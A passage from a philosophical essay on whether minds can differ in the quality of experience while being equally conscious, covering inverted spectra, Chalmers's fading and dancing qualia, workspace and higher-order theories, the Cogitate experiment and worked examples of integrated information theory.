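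Daniel Dennett and others doubt the later steps. Perhaps coals look red to her again once she calls them red without thinking and remembers nothing unusual. But the weak claim doesn't depend on those steps. On the first morning, she reports that the quality of her experience has changed, and we have no reason to think she became more or less conscious overnight.

Another objection is that the relations between colours are asymmetrical. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so if the sister's blue and yellow had changed places, she would say that the strongest blues were lighter than the strongest yellows, and her brother would disagree. People can also distinguish more shades between blue and red than between yellow and green. And dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue. Critics of the inverted spectrum often appeal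 to such asymmetries, according to *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion* (Sundström, 2002). An undetectable swap requires two people's colour experiences to have different qualities but the same structure, and swapping colours that are related asymmetrically would change the structure.

Shoemaker replied that we could consider someone who sees only in shades of grey, which seem easier to invert. Ned Block suggested creatures whose colour experience lacks such asymmetries. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that neither suggestion works, because every possible colour space must be asymmetrical.

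Much of this dispute is about functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its links to other mental states. The inverted spectrum refutes functionalism only if the two people are functionally alike, so critics of functionalism want a swap that no test could reveal. The weak claim needs only a difference in quality, whether or not a test could reveal it.

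Smaller differences of this kind probably exist. In a 1968 experiment by Hurvich and colleagues, 50 people with normal colour vision differed over which light looked purely green, with answers ranging from 490 to 520 nanometres. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a light only 15 nanometres away from someone's pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to them. So the same light probably looks pure green to one person and bluish to another, and neither seems more conscious. Vision scientists once thought that the genetics of colour blindness might produce a few people for whom red and green are completely exchanged, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* describes this as now unlikely.

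The asymmetries are a bigger problem for the assumption that the amounts are equal. There are fewer distinguishable yellowish greens than bluish reds, so if bluish reds looked yellowish green to the sister, some shades that her brother can tell apart would look the same to her. Her colour experience would be slightly less rich than his. If richness measures the amount of consciousness, the swap has changed the amount as well as the quality. On the other measures, such as wakefulness or subjectivity, losing a few shades gives no reason to call her less conscious.

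### Whether quality is only structure

Structuralists about quality object to the inverted spectrum for a different reason. They think we can characterise an experience only through its relations to other experiences, as *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (Paßler and Doerig, 2024) explains. For example, we can say that blue looks more like purple than like orange, but not what it looks like on its own. Researchers turn many such judgements into distances on a map. Hues form a ring on this map, even though the wavelengths of light form a line.

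Lee and Fink distinguish methodological structuralists, who think that science can reveal only the structure of experience, from ontic structuralists, who go further and think that there is nothing more to reveal. For an ontic structuralist, a swap that preserves every relation between experiences changes nothing. The brother and sister would then have exactly the same experience, so they could not serve as an example in the argument for the weak claim.

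However, this works only against a perfect swap. If colour space is asymmetric, exchanging red and green changes some relations, and an ontic structuralist can agree that the quality of experience has changed. She can also agree that a red wall and a blue wall look different to one person, since red and blue have different places in the structure. So the weak claim still holds even if structure is all there is.

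The ontic view also has trouble with swaps within one person's life. Suppose someone who sees only greys wakes to find that snow looks black and coal looks white, while all the relations among the shades are unchanged. She would notice at once. The structuralist can reply that the relations include those between this morning's experiences and the ones she remembers, and these have changed. But no such memory links a brother's experiences to his sister's, so the structuralist has to say either that their experiences are the same or that comparing them makes no sense. Some philosophers do accept that different people's experiences cannot be compared, but that is a strong claim to accept in order to rule out the swap.

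Researchers can now compare the structures of different people's colour experience without assuming that the same object looks the same to everyone. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people to judge how similar pairs of colours looked, using 93 colours in all. They pooled the answers by group and had a program match one group's colours to another's using only the pattern of similarities, without labels showing which colour was which.

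When both groups had typical colour vision, the program matched a colour in one group to the same colour in the other 51 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. The right colour was among its five best matches 94 per cent of the time. It could not match the colour-blind participants to those with typical vision. Its success with typical participants suggests that colour space is asymmetrical. If exchanging red and green left the pattern unchanged, the program should have matched reds to greens about as often as reds to reds.

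The experiment does not show that red looks the same to everyone. Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as necessary for having the same experiences, but not sufficient. They also compared groups rather than individuals, because each participant judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs. Averaging could easily hide a few people with unusual colour experience. The philosopher Keith Allen notes in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that large language models can produce colour similarities that match people's, but it doesn't follow that they experience colours. Only an ontic structuralist could infer what an experience is like from a matching structure, and even she would first need to know that there was an experience.

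### Fading qualia

If two people's experiences can differ in quality, something about the people must explain the difference. David Chalmers argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that the material of their brains does not explain it. "Qualia" means the qualities of conscious experience.

Chalmers's argument concerns functional organisation. To describe a system's functional organisation, we list its parts and the states each can be in, then specify how each part's next state depends on the other parts and the system's inputs, and how the system's outputs depend on its parts' states. We leave out what the parts are made of. The description is fine-grained if it is detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, describing every neuron is probably enough. Chalmers holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained organisation,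 in corresponding states, have exactly the same experience. He offers this as a law of nature and accepts that exceptions are conceivable.

Chalmers tests the principle by supposing that it is false and that a silicon copy of a man's brain, which he calls Robot, has no experience at all. In the thought experiment, the man is at a basketball game, watching players in bright red and yellow while the crowd shouts. An engineer replaces one of his neurons with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did, then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and continues until the whole brain is silicon. The man's functional organisation never changes, so he behaves throughout as he would have without the replacements. But at the end he is just like Robot, so by assumption he experiences nothing.

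His experience could have vanished all at once. Replacing a single neuron would then have ended his whole experience of the basketball game, and swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth could turn the experience on and off. Chalmers finds this very implausible because no known fundamental law contains a jump of this kind.

Otherwise his experience must have faded. Chalmers calls the man at a halfway stage Joe. The uniforms might look pale pink to Joe, the shouting might sound like a distant rumble, and his headache might be only a twinge. Yet Joe still says the colours are bright and complains about the noise, because his organisation is the same as before. He is rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks this is also very unlikely. When people become drowsy, their experience fades, but so does their ability to respond and tell things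 apart. Since both possibilities are implausible, Robot is probably conscious.

John Searle described a different outcome, in which the patient realises with horror that he is going blind and tries to say so, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's brain has no room for this realisation, because its organisation is the same as when he was enjoying the game and the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did then.

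### Dancing qualia

The fading argument suggests that a silicon brain would be conscious, but its experience might still differ from the original's. For example, the silicon copy might see blue where the man sees red. A gradual change from red to blue would not leave anyone in Joe's position, because people at every stage could still have vivid experiences and notice the same distinctions. Chalmers therefore needs another argument against inverted colours.

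He divides the replacement into ten equal stages. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must produce a noticeable change in colour, since ten unnoticeable changes could not add up to the whole difference. At that stage, the engineer leaves the original tenth of the brain in place and installs the silicon version beside it, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of the brain.

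The man looks at an apple while the engineer flips the switch back and forth. If the material matters, the colour he experiences changes with each flip. For simplicity, Chalmers supposes that it changes between red and blue. But both circuits affect the rest of the brain in exactly the same way, so the man does not flinch or remark on anything. He could give the apple his full attention and never notice the changes. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistakes and concludes that the colour would not change.

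Chalmers acknowledges gaps in the argument. It does not rule out a shift between two shades of red too close to tell apart, or an unattended change at the edge of vision. It also cannot be used to directly compare circuits that run at very different speeds, because a much faster circuit would not work properly with the rest of the brain. But he considers it arbitrary to suppose that experience depends on the material only in these cases.

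### Whether people would notice

Both arguments rely on the idea that a rational, attentive person would notice a large change in their own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects this for the switch. If the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same before and after, it is not absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real change. People usually notice when an apple changes colour, but the signals also change in those cases, so experience of ordinary brains tells us little about the switch.

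Chalmers distinguishes Joe from blind patients who insist that they can see, because their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is working normally. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) reports Block's objection that if Joe's experience has faded and he cannot tell, then his introspection is failing. Calling it healthy because his organisation is unchanged assumes that only organisation matters.

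Mogensen's own reply is that it may be indeterminate whether Joe still has his original vivid experience, but he definitely does not have a duller one. Joe therefore need not be mistaken about a faded experience. Suppose that experience is a certain pattern of activity in a brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that the thing producing it is a brain. Mogensen compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else.

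This reply faces a difficulty if the engineer first replaces all the neurons that handle vision, because it then seems that the man should lose his sight but keep his hearing, again without noticing. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that activity in one part of the brain contributes to experience only as part of a pattern across the whole brain. This assumption is controversial, but rejecting it may not help Chalmers. On some rival theories, activity at the back of the brain can produce visual experience by itself, and the person need not be able to report that experience. That would undermine the assumption that people generally notice what they experience.

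Chalmers shows that denying his principle has strange consequences, but he does not claim that this proves the principle. Someone who already doubts introspection or thinks that consciousness can be indeterminate will find these consequences much easier to accept.

### Less experience of the same quality

Bostrom proposes that Joe's experience might instead fade in quantity while its quality stayed the same, as in the fractional experiences he attributes to unreliable computers. The uniforms would look as bright and the crowd would sound as loud as before, so Joe's reports would be accurate.

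Mogensen objects that this does not explain what happens at the end of the series. If reducing the quantity always preserves the quality, Robot still has the experience and is conscious. If Robot has no experience, a vivid experience must disappear at the last step, which is the sudden disappearance that Chalmers rejected. But Bostrom has a reasonable answer to the second half of this objection. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, so if each replacement removed an equal share, the last one would remove only a hundred-billionth of an experience rather than a whole one.

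A more serious problem is explaining why the quantity would fall. In Bostrom's examples, parts become unreliable or partly separate, but Chalmers's chips work exactly as the neurons did. Bostrom's examples also assume that a suitable computer would be conscious, which suggests that Robot would have a whole experience. His reply is therefore most useful to someone who has another reason to think that silicon cannot support consciousness. Bostrom says only that it weakens one argument for Chalmers's principle, which could still be true.

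The reply also does not help with the apple that changes from red to blue, because that is a change in quality. It would apply to a version of the switch where the silicon circuit supported no experience, because flipping the switch could then change the amount of consciousness without changing anything the man could notice.

### From colours to whole ways of experiencing

Even an exact swap of red and green would be a local difference. The sister sees the same tomatoes in the same places as her brother, and her view can be just as sharp and unified, with the same tomato in focus. Only some of the colours differ, and colour is part of what she experiences rather than how she experiences it. Swapping every colour, or every pitch as well, would make a bigger difference of the same kind. The strong claim is about differences between minds that are more like the difference between seeing a whole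 scene and seeing its objects separately.

Structuralists have no reason to deny that such minds differ in quality, because breaking up a scene changes how the experiences in it relate to one another. But if Chalmers is right, a change of material alone could not produce this difference. If flipping a switch broke up a man's view of a room, he would surely notice, but he could not notice if his functional organisation stayed the same. So two architectures could differ in how experience is given only if they differed in functional organisation. They might still behave alike, since systems with different internal organisation can produce the same behaviour.

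We cannot learn from the replacement arguments whether two such architectures could be equally conscious, because Chalmers keeps the organisation fixed at every step. The strong claim depends on what happens to the amount of consciousness when the organisation changes.

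## Theories that separate being conscious from what experience is like

A change in a system's organisation affects how conscious the system is only if it affects whatever makes the system conscious. On some theories, this is one mechanism among many, and what experience is like depends mainly on the material the mechanism works on. The mechanism is roughly like the lamp in a slide projector, and the material is like the slide, which determines the picture. If so, two minds could easily be equally conscious and have very different experiences. But a projector also has a lens, and a badly focused lens blurs every slide. The strong claim is about differences that, like the lens's focus, affect experience in general, so we need to know whether a theory treats such differences as part of what makes a mind conscious.

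### Global workspace theory

A driver can steer around a pothole without noticing it, because her visual system can guide her hands unaided. If she notices it, she can also remember it, mention it to a passenger and plan another route home. The psychologist Bernard Baars built global workspace theory on this contrast. He proposed that many specialised processes work unconsciously and in parallel, and that a few of their results enter a workspace, a network that makes them available to memory, speech, planning and other systems. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025) explain in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness* that, on this theory, a state is conscious if the network broadcasts it widely enough. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed a neural version of the theory. They give a large role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and call entry into the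 workspace "ignition", a late surge of activity across connected regions.

In global workspace theory, the quality of experience depends on which contents the workspace broadcasts. Lee calls this a container theory because what it is like to be someone depends on what is in her container. If consciousness is subjectivity, which he compares to the light in a room, then consciousness is the container.

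Suppose first that the amount of consciousness depends only on whether a workspace is in use. Two workspaces could differ in how they handle everything that enters them. One might broadcast a single item strongly and the rest faintly, while another broadcasts several items evenly. Their owners would divide experience into focus and background differently, but they would be equally conscious because both have a workspace in use, so the strong claim follows. However, this measure has only one value above zero, so someone whose workspace contains only a faint hum counts as no less conscious than someone watching a firework display. People who think consciousness comes in degrees will object that the measure leaves those degrees out.

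Capacity is a more informative measure. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* describes the workspace as a memory with limited storage that holds information for only a few seconds. Two workspaces might each have room for six items. The first holds a comb, a spoon, a cup and the three spatial relations between them. The second holds six objects and no relations. Both are full, but one mind sees a small scene and the other sees a collection of separate things. If the workspaces always divided their space in these ways, their owners' experiences would always differ in unity, even though their capacity was the same.

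This example supports the strong claim only if a relation takes up exactly as much room as an object. The need for a similar conversion made it hard to compare the crow with the person. The two minds also experience different things, since only one sees where the comb is relative to the cup.

Capacity is also questionable as a measure of consciousness, because a workspace has a capacity even when it is idle. If two people stare at the same blank wall, it would be odd to call one of them more conscious just because her workspace could hold one more item.

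The theory itself may be wrong about what makes states conscious. Rosenthal and Weisberg describe a theatre director who struggles to stage a crucial scene until the solution suddenly comes to her. She presumably found it through the flexible cooperation between systems that the workspace is supposed to provide, but she did so unconsciously. A defender could reply that she could not describe the solution or act on it until it became conscious, so it had not yet reached all the relevant systems. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory depend on which systems a broadcast has to reach, and how many.

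### Whether any account of quality will fit

Consciousness researchers usually assume that they can combine any theory of what makes states conscious with any theory of their quality. In *Quality space computations for consciousness*, Fleming and Shea (2024) argue that some combinations work badly. A quality space is a map of the similarities between possible experiences. Hues, for example, form a ring on such a map. On a modest view, people experience only the relations between things they are currently experiencing, such as a red cup and an orange one. A bolder view is that the whole map affects what each experience is like. Fleming and Shea compare this to the dot on a phone's map, which shows where someone is in relation to everything else on the screen. On the bolder view, a creature whose only possible experience was one flash of light would not see the flash as any particular colour.

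In Dehaene's version of global workspace theory, the workspace repeats the full content of a sensory state. If the bolder view is right, the workspace would have to repeat the structure of the whole colour map every time someone saw red. Other versions avoid this problem by holding that the workspace makes sensory activity available to other systems without copying it, so the wider organisation of the sensory areas can contribute directly to the quality of experience.

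The leaner versions also support the strong claim better. In them, the workspace only shares what the senses produce, so two brains could have identical workspaces but very differently organised senses. If the workspace also had to copy the relevant structure, a change in the quality of experience would require a change in what the workspace does, and perhaps in how much capacity it needs.

### Higher-order theory and quality spaces

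A woman can be jealous without being aware of it. If a friend tells her so and she believes him, she knows that she is jealous, but the jealousy may still not be conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) use a case like this in *Higher-order theories of consciousness* to explain their theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when someone is aware of herself as being in it and this awareness seems to her not to depend on evidence or inference. Rosenthal thinks the awareness is a thought, such as "I am seeing red". This higher-order thought is usually unconscious. If it had to be conscious, it would need a further thought about it, and so on without end.

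Rosenthal has a separate theory of mental qualities, the properties that distinguish a perception of red from a perception of green. In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, Rosenthal (2025) explains how an experimenter could in principle map them. The experimenter starts with one colour sample and changes it until a creature can only just tell the new sample from the old one. The experimenter then repeats this from each new sample, varying the colour in every possible way, until further changes make it imperceptible. This produces a map of all the colours the creature can distinguish. The mental qualities form a matching map, where each quality has the same place as the colour it lets the creature pick out. The creature never has to describe its experience, and correct guesses are enough to show that it can tell two samples apart.

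In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2023) uses this approach to argue against undetectable colour inversion. He claims that if a quality space were symmetrical, a creature could not distinguish the stimuli on one side from those on the other. This does not seem to follow, because two colours in symmetrical positions could still be separated by many just noticeable differences. Similarly, the two ends of an unmarked ruler are symmetrical but still 30 centimetres apart.

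Rosenthal's evidence that mental qualities can be unconscious is stronger. In an experiment by Diana Raffman, people compared pairs of colour patches that were identical or too similar for them to notice a difference. Whenever they judged a pair to be the same, they adjusted a disc to match it. As the wavelengths of the patches gradually increased, so did those of the discs, even when people had called two different patches identical. Rosenthal concludes that their perceptions differed in quality without their being aware of it.

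A sceptic could say that the unnoticed differences were only differences in neural processing. Rosenthal replies that if such processing could explain unconscious discrimination, it could explain conscious discrimination too, and conscious qualities would have no explanatory role. But the same processing might occur in both cases and give rise to a quality only in the conscious case. Alex Byrne, who argued for intentionalism, goes further in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*. He denies that there are any mental qualities of the kind Rosenthal describes, and argues that Rosenthal's remaining insights lead to a theory of consciousness without higher-order thoughts.

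### The wine taster

In Rosenthal's two theories, a perception's place on the map fixes its quality, and awareness makes it conscious. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Rosenthal and Weisberg, 2008) gives an example that makes this division between quality and consciousness doubtful. Someone new to wine may find that several wines taste the same, then begin to taste differences between them after learning the vocabulary. With the new words she acquires new concepts, which let her have finer thoughts about her own sensations.

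Rosenthal and Weisberg use the wine example to support their theory. They argue that if thoughts can make what an experience is like more fine-grained, thoughts can presumably also make it like something in the first place. This inference is weak, because thoughts could change what an experience is like without being enough to make it like something. The example also makes it harder to separate consciousness from quality. Suppose the wine produces the same mental qualities before and after the lessons, and only the drinker's concepts have improved. If the wine now tastes different to her, then the awareness that makes the taste conscious also helps determine what the taste is like.

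Perhaps the lessons improved her palate instead. In that case she can distinguish more flavours, and the taste has changed for reasons unrelated to higher-order thoughts. An experimenter could test this by asking beginners to guess which of two glasses matches a third. If they usually guess correctly while saying that all three taste the same, they already have the different mental qualities and lack only awareness of the difference. Raffman's results make that outcome plausible, but lessons could easily improve both the palate and the awareness.

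Another worry is that people experience many more shades and flavours than they have words for. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that comparative concepts, such as "lighter than", can pick out fine differences. This fits the fact that two close shades often look the same when seen one after the other but different side by side.

Rosenthal accepts that awareness determines what an experience is like, even when it misrepresents the perception. He cites an experiment by John Grimes, who altered pictures during viewers' eye movements, when almost no visual information reaches the cortex. In one case, 18 per cent of viewers failed to notice a prominent object change from green to red. Rosenthal thinks these viewers' visual systems then registered red while they still seemed to see green. On his view, they had the conscious experience of seeing green, though the unconscious red quality could still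 affect their behaviour. In a later replication, some people who missed a change did report still seeing the original item.

Berger and Brown explain in *Rosenthal's Representationalism* that, on Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, two people with exactly the same higher-order thoughts have the same experience, even if one of them has no underlying perception. The theory also implies that the thoughts "I see red" and "I see crimson" produce different experiences.

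Rosenthal's mental qualities are therefore not the same as quality in the sense of what an experience is like. A perception can have a mental quality without there being anything it is like to have it. What an experience is like depends on the higher-order thought that also makes the perception conscious. The theory still distinguishes the occurrence of this thought, which makes someone conscious, from what the thought represents, which determines what her experience is like.

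Whether the strong claim follows depends on how we measure the amount of consciousness. If all that matters is that the right kind of thought occurs, the wine taster is exactly as conscious before her lessons as after them. A mind aware of all its states only in coarse terms could be as conscious as one aware of them in fine detail. But if the amount depends on how much detail the thoughts contain, the lessons make her more conscious, and so does any general increase in the sharpness of experience.

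Fleming and Shea describe a simpler higher-order theory, in which a mechanism marks sensory activity as reliable enough to become conscious without representing its content again. This separates the two questions better, because the mark does not represent the taste of the wine. However, the mechanism responds to the strength or precision of the sensory signal. If that strength measured the amount of consciousness, the strong claim would hold only for differences in quality that left the strength unchanged, and differences in sharpness would probably change it.

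### Whether every experience is given as mine

The philosopher Dan Zahavi works in phenomenology, a tradition that begins with careful description of experience. He is the main defender of the view that every experience is given to its subject as her own. When a woman hears a chord, the hearing is present to her in a way that it is to no one else, even if she isn't thinking about herself. According to Rosenthal and Weisberg, Zahavi holds that this basic self-awareness has no further explanation.

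On this view, a state is conscious because it is present to its subject in this way, and this "mineness" is one aspect of its quality. The other aspects come from what the subject experiences and every other feature of how she experiences it. Mineness stays constant while these vary, so it is a natural candidate for what Lee calls subjectivity. If the amount of consciousness is the amount of mineness, and mineness never varies, then all conscious minds are equally conscious and the strong claim follows.

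But mineness may not come in amounts. Millière (2019), in *Are there degrees of self-consciousness?*, considers several versions of the claim that self-consciousness comes in degrees and concludes that none is both coherent and particularly plausible. This helps Zahavi explain why mineness would not vary. It also makes the equality less interesting, because two minds would be equally conscious only in the sense that both have mineness.

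Two psychiatric symptoms seem to show that mineness can disappear. People with depersonalisation feel detached from themselves. They may say that their own voice sounds like a stranger's, or that they seem to be watching themselves act, though they usually know that this isn't really happening. People with thought insertion, a symptom of schizophrenia, report that some thoughts in their minds belong to someone else. If mineness is the feeling that one's thoughts and sensations are one's own, it is missing or much reduced in both cases.

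Defenders of constancy reply that the alien thought still appears in the patient's own mind, just as a man whose own voice sounds like a stranger's still hears it. If the thought occurred only to her neighbour, she would have no reason to complain of it. She may lack the sense of having produced the thought.

This reply preserves constancy by giving mineness so little content that it is hard to see what it adds to the fact that every experience happens to someone. Similarly, every photograph is taken from somewhere, but the camera does not appear in the picture. A defender could answer that a photograph does show its point of view, and that mineness is present in experience in a similar way. That may be right, but patients' reports cannot confirm it, because any thought a patient reports is one she has had.

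A thicker kind of mineness can vary, which may be more useful to the strong claim. Someone with depersonalisation might see the same room in the same detail and be just as alert, while everything she experiences feels less like her own. All of her experience would then be given to her differently, without any obvious change in wakefulness or richness. This would not show that two different architectures can be equally conscious, since the episode might be a temporary change in one brain. Some people with the condition also describe their experience as dull or dreamlike, so its intensity may have fallen.

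### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate consortium directly tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory, which identifies each experience with a structure of causes and effects. Before neutral researchers collected the data, supporters of both theories agreed on their predictions and on what would count as failure. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

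The 256 participants looked at clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture faced left, right or forwards and lasted 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for two particular targets, such as one face and one object, so the researchers could compare pictures that mattered to the task with those that did not. Functional MRI measured blood flow in 120 people, and magnetoencephalography measured the magnetic fields of brain activity in 102. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

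| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the brain carries information about the picture** | Predicted: prefrontal cortex. Found for the kind of picture, but mostly not for its orientation | Predicted: the back of the cortex, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal signals. Found |
| **How long the activity lasts** | Predicted: a prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears. Only the first was clear | Predicted: activity at the back of the cortex for as long as the picture lasts. Found for the kind of picture, but not for the orientation of faces |
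| **Which areas become synchronised** | Predicted: a brief link between prefrontal and visual areas. Absent on the planned measure, but present on a second one | Predicted: a lasting link within the back of the cortex. Only brief links appeared |

The most serious failure for workspace theory was the missing second burst of activity when a picture ended. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed activity at both the start and the end of a picture, although the same method found this pattern elsewhere in the brain. The most serious failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchronisation, because the theory holds that connections within a network determine experience. Even its successful prediction about duration rested on only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex, which stayed active for as long as the picture lasted.

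Neither set of failures refutes a theory's central idea. Ferrante and colleagues tested proposals about where and how the brain implements each theory, because the central ideas are hard to test directly. Supporters can therefore revise the proposed location or timing. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the consortium declined to declare a winner, that supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data, and that some higher-order theories share the prediction about prefrontal cortex. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

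The orientation results have some bearing on quality. Participants presumably saw which way the faces were turned, but the researchers found little or no trace of this in prefrontal cortex. This is a problem for the idea that a prefrontal workspace repeats everything people experience, but less of a problem for lean theories, in which the visual areas can represent the details.

The experiment is almost irrelevant to the amount of consciousness. Everyone was awake and every picture was easy to see, so the researchers were comparing different conscious experiences rather than different amounts of consciousness. They did not measure the capacity of anyone's workspace or calculate integrated information theory's Φ. Even if the results had fully supported either theory, they would not have shown whether someone looking at a face was exactly as conscious as someone looking at a letter.

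### The price of separate explanations

Explaining consciousness and quality separately has practical advantages. Researchers can map which colours a bee distinguishes without first deciding whether bees are conscious, and they can correct mistakes in the map without giving up their theory of consciousness. The separation also makes the strong claim easy to understand. A crow and a person might both have a workspace, or both be aware of their own mental states, while one sees a unified scene and the other sees it in pieces.

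However, these theories most easily support the claim that two different experiences are equally conscious if being conscious is all or nothing. If the amount of consciousness depends on the capacity of a workspace or the detail of someone's awareness, a change in the unity or sharpness of experience can change the amount as well. Knowing that a workspace has broadcast a taste also does not explain why the taste is of plums rather than pepper. Explaining that requires a separate theory of quality, and as Fleming and Shea argue, not every theory of quality fits every theory of consciousness.

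A theory that derived the quality of experience and the amount of consciousness from the same structure would not need to join two explanations. It could also, in principle, predict how rewiring a brain would affect both. But its supporters would have to calculate both again for the rewired brain, and could not assume that the amount stays fixed when the quality changes.

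## Integrated information theory: one structure fixes both

Integrated information theory (IIT) is the best-known attempt to derive the quality of experience and the amount of consciousness from a single structure. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues present its current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023). They start by listing the properties they think every conceivable experience must have. For example, when a woman wakes up and sees a white wall, her bed and her own body, her experience exists for her, it is this particular experience, and it is a single whole. It has definite limits, which exclude the wall behind her head. It is also structured, with her body on the bed and the bed in the room. Albantakis and colleagues then ask what a physical system must be like to have an experience with these properties.

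Albantakis and colleagues leave the flow of time and the division into figure and background off their list of essential properties, because an experience without them is conceivable, and they think dreams, meditation and drugs can produce such experiences. So IIT, unlike Watzl's theory of attention, allows a mind to be conscious without a centre and a periphery. They include unity, arguing that anyone who tries to imagine an experience that is not unified ends up imagining two unified experiences. On this view, a patient with Bálint's syndrome who sees the comb but not the spoon still has a unified experience, though perhaps one with fewer relations in it.

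### From units to a complex

IIT describes a system as a set of units, such as neurons that are either firing or silent. For every state the system could be in, the description gives the probability of each state it could enter next. Nothing else about the units matters, including what they are made of.

A made-up example simple enough to work out by hand is a ring of five units, each ON or OFF. At every step, each unit copies the one before it. All five are now ON, so they will certainly all be ON at the next step.

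The first calculation measures how strongly the system's present state determines its next one:

intrinsic information = p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability of the next state given the present one, and q is its probability if the present state were picked at random. The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability above chance. Multiplying by p lowers the result for systems that could easily go into several states. For the five units, p is 1 and, because there are 32 possible states, q is 1/32. The intrinsic information is therefore 5 "ibits", the theory's unit. A similar formula measures how strongly the present state points to a particular earlier state, and it also gives 5.

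Unreliable parts reduce these values sharply. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of four reliable units with 4 ibits in each direction. Changing one unit so that it entered the expected state with a probability of only 0.6 reduced both values to 1.95.

The next calculation tests whether the system works as a whole. It divides the system into parts, replaces the signals between them with random noise, and measures how much less well the system determines its own next state:

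integrated information = p × log₂(p / p after the cut)

Suppose the cut separates two neighbouring units in the ring from the other three. It breaks two connections, so two units now have only an even chance of being ON. The probability that all five will be ON falls from 1 to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits.

A system is only as integrated as its weakest point, which the theory defines as the cut that causes the smallest loss. To compare cuts fairly, each loss is divided by the largest loss that a cut of that kind could cause. Blocking signals in only one direction would cause a loss of 1 ibit in the ring, but it would also affect half as many possible connections, so the two cuts tie. A rule for ties selects the cut with the larger loss. The system integrated information, φs, is the loss at the weakest point before division, using the smaller of the losses for causes and effects. For the ring, φs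 is 2 ibits. If any one of the five connections were missing, φs would be zero, because some units would then affect the rest without being affected in return.

Several overlapping sets of units can have a positive φs, but only the one with the highest value, which IIT calls a complex, is conscious. In a three-unit network from Albantakis and colleagues, one pair has a φs of 0.17, all three units together have 0.13, and one member of the pair has 0.04 by itself. The pair is therefore the complex, and the third unit is excluded even though it is connected to the pair. The same rule determines whether the units of a brain are neurons, groups of neurons or something smaller. In the ring of five, signals return to where they started only by passing through all five units, so the whole ring is the complex.

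### From a complex to an experience

φs identifies what is conscious. To work out what its experience is like, IIT considers every subset of units in the complex. A subset contributes a causal distinction if it has a cause and an effect within the complex that its parts do not account for separately. Each distinction has its own value, φd, which measures how much a cut would weaken it. In the ring, the fact that unit 3 is ON means that unit 2 was ON and unit 4 will be ON. This is a distinction with a φd of 1. Units 3 and 4 together do nothing beyond what each does separately, so the pair adds no distinction, and neither does any larger group. The ring has five distinctions out of a possible 31.

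Distinctions are related when their causes or effects involve the same unit in the same state. For example, unit 1 will turn unit 2 ON, and unit 3 is ON because unit 2 was ON. The distinctions for units 1 and 3 both specify unit 2 as ON, so they are related. Each distinction's value is divided evenly among the units it specifies, and the relation's value, φr, is the smallest share that falls on the overlap. Here, each distinction has a value of 1 divided between two units, and they share one unit, so φr is 0.5. The ring has five relations like this.

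The distinctions and relations together form the Φ-structure, and IIT's central claim is that an experience is identical to this structure. For example, Albantakis and colleagues describe a system that can specify three units individually and all together, but not in pairs, so it has no basis for putting them in order. If it could also specify the first pair and the last pair, the overlaps would place the middle unit between the other two.

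How the distinctions and relations fit together is the quality of the experience. The amount of consciousness is the sum of their values:

Φ = sum of all φd + sum of all φr

For the ring, this is (5 × 1) + (5 × 0.5), or 7.5 ibits. Albantakis and colleagues calculated a Φ of 7.65 for a similar ring of six slightly noisy units, with one unit ON and the rest OFF. The method above gives the same figure. The noise reduces each of the six distinctions to about 0.96 ibits, and each of the four relations is worth half as much. The other two possible relations are missing because the distinctions specify different states for the unit they share.

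Earlier versions of IIT calculated the amount differently. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) defined Φ as the information that the two sides of a system can exchange across its weakest dividing line, which is closer to what the theory now calls φs. The quality of consciousness was the whole table of such exchanges between subsets of the system. By 2009, the theory represented each experience as a shape in a space with one axis for every possible state of the system, and Φ was the height of the shape. In all three versions the structure determines the amount, but Φ was a single feature of the structure in the first two and is now a total of everything in it.

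### Why the dependence runs one way

Φ is the sum of the values in a structure, so two systems with the same structure must have the same Φ. But systems with the same Φ can have different structures, because different values can add up to the same total. For example, a structure with two distinctions worth 3 each and one relation worth 2 would have a Φ of 8, and so would a structure with three distinctions worth 2 each and two relations worth 1 each. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic and do not come from any network.

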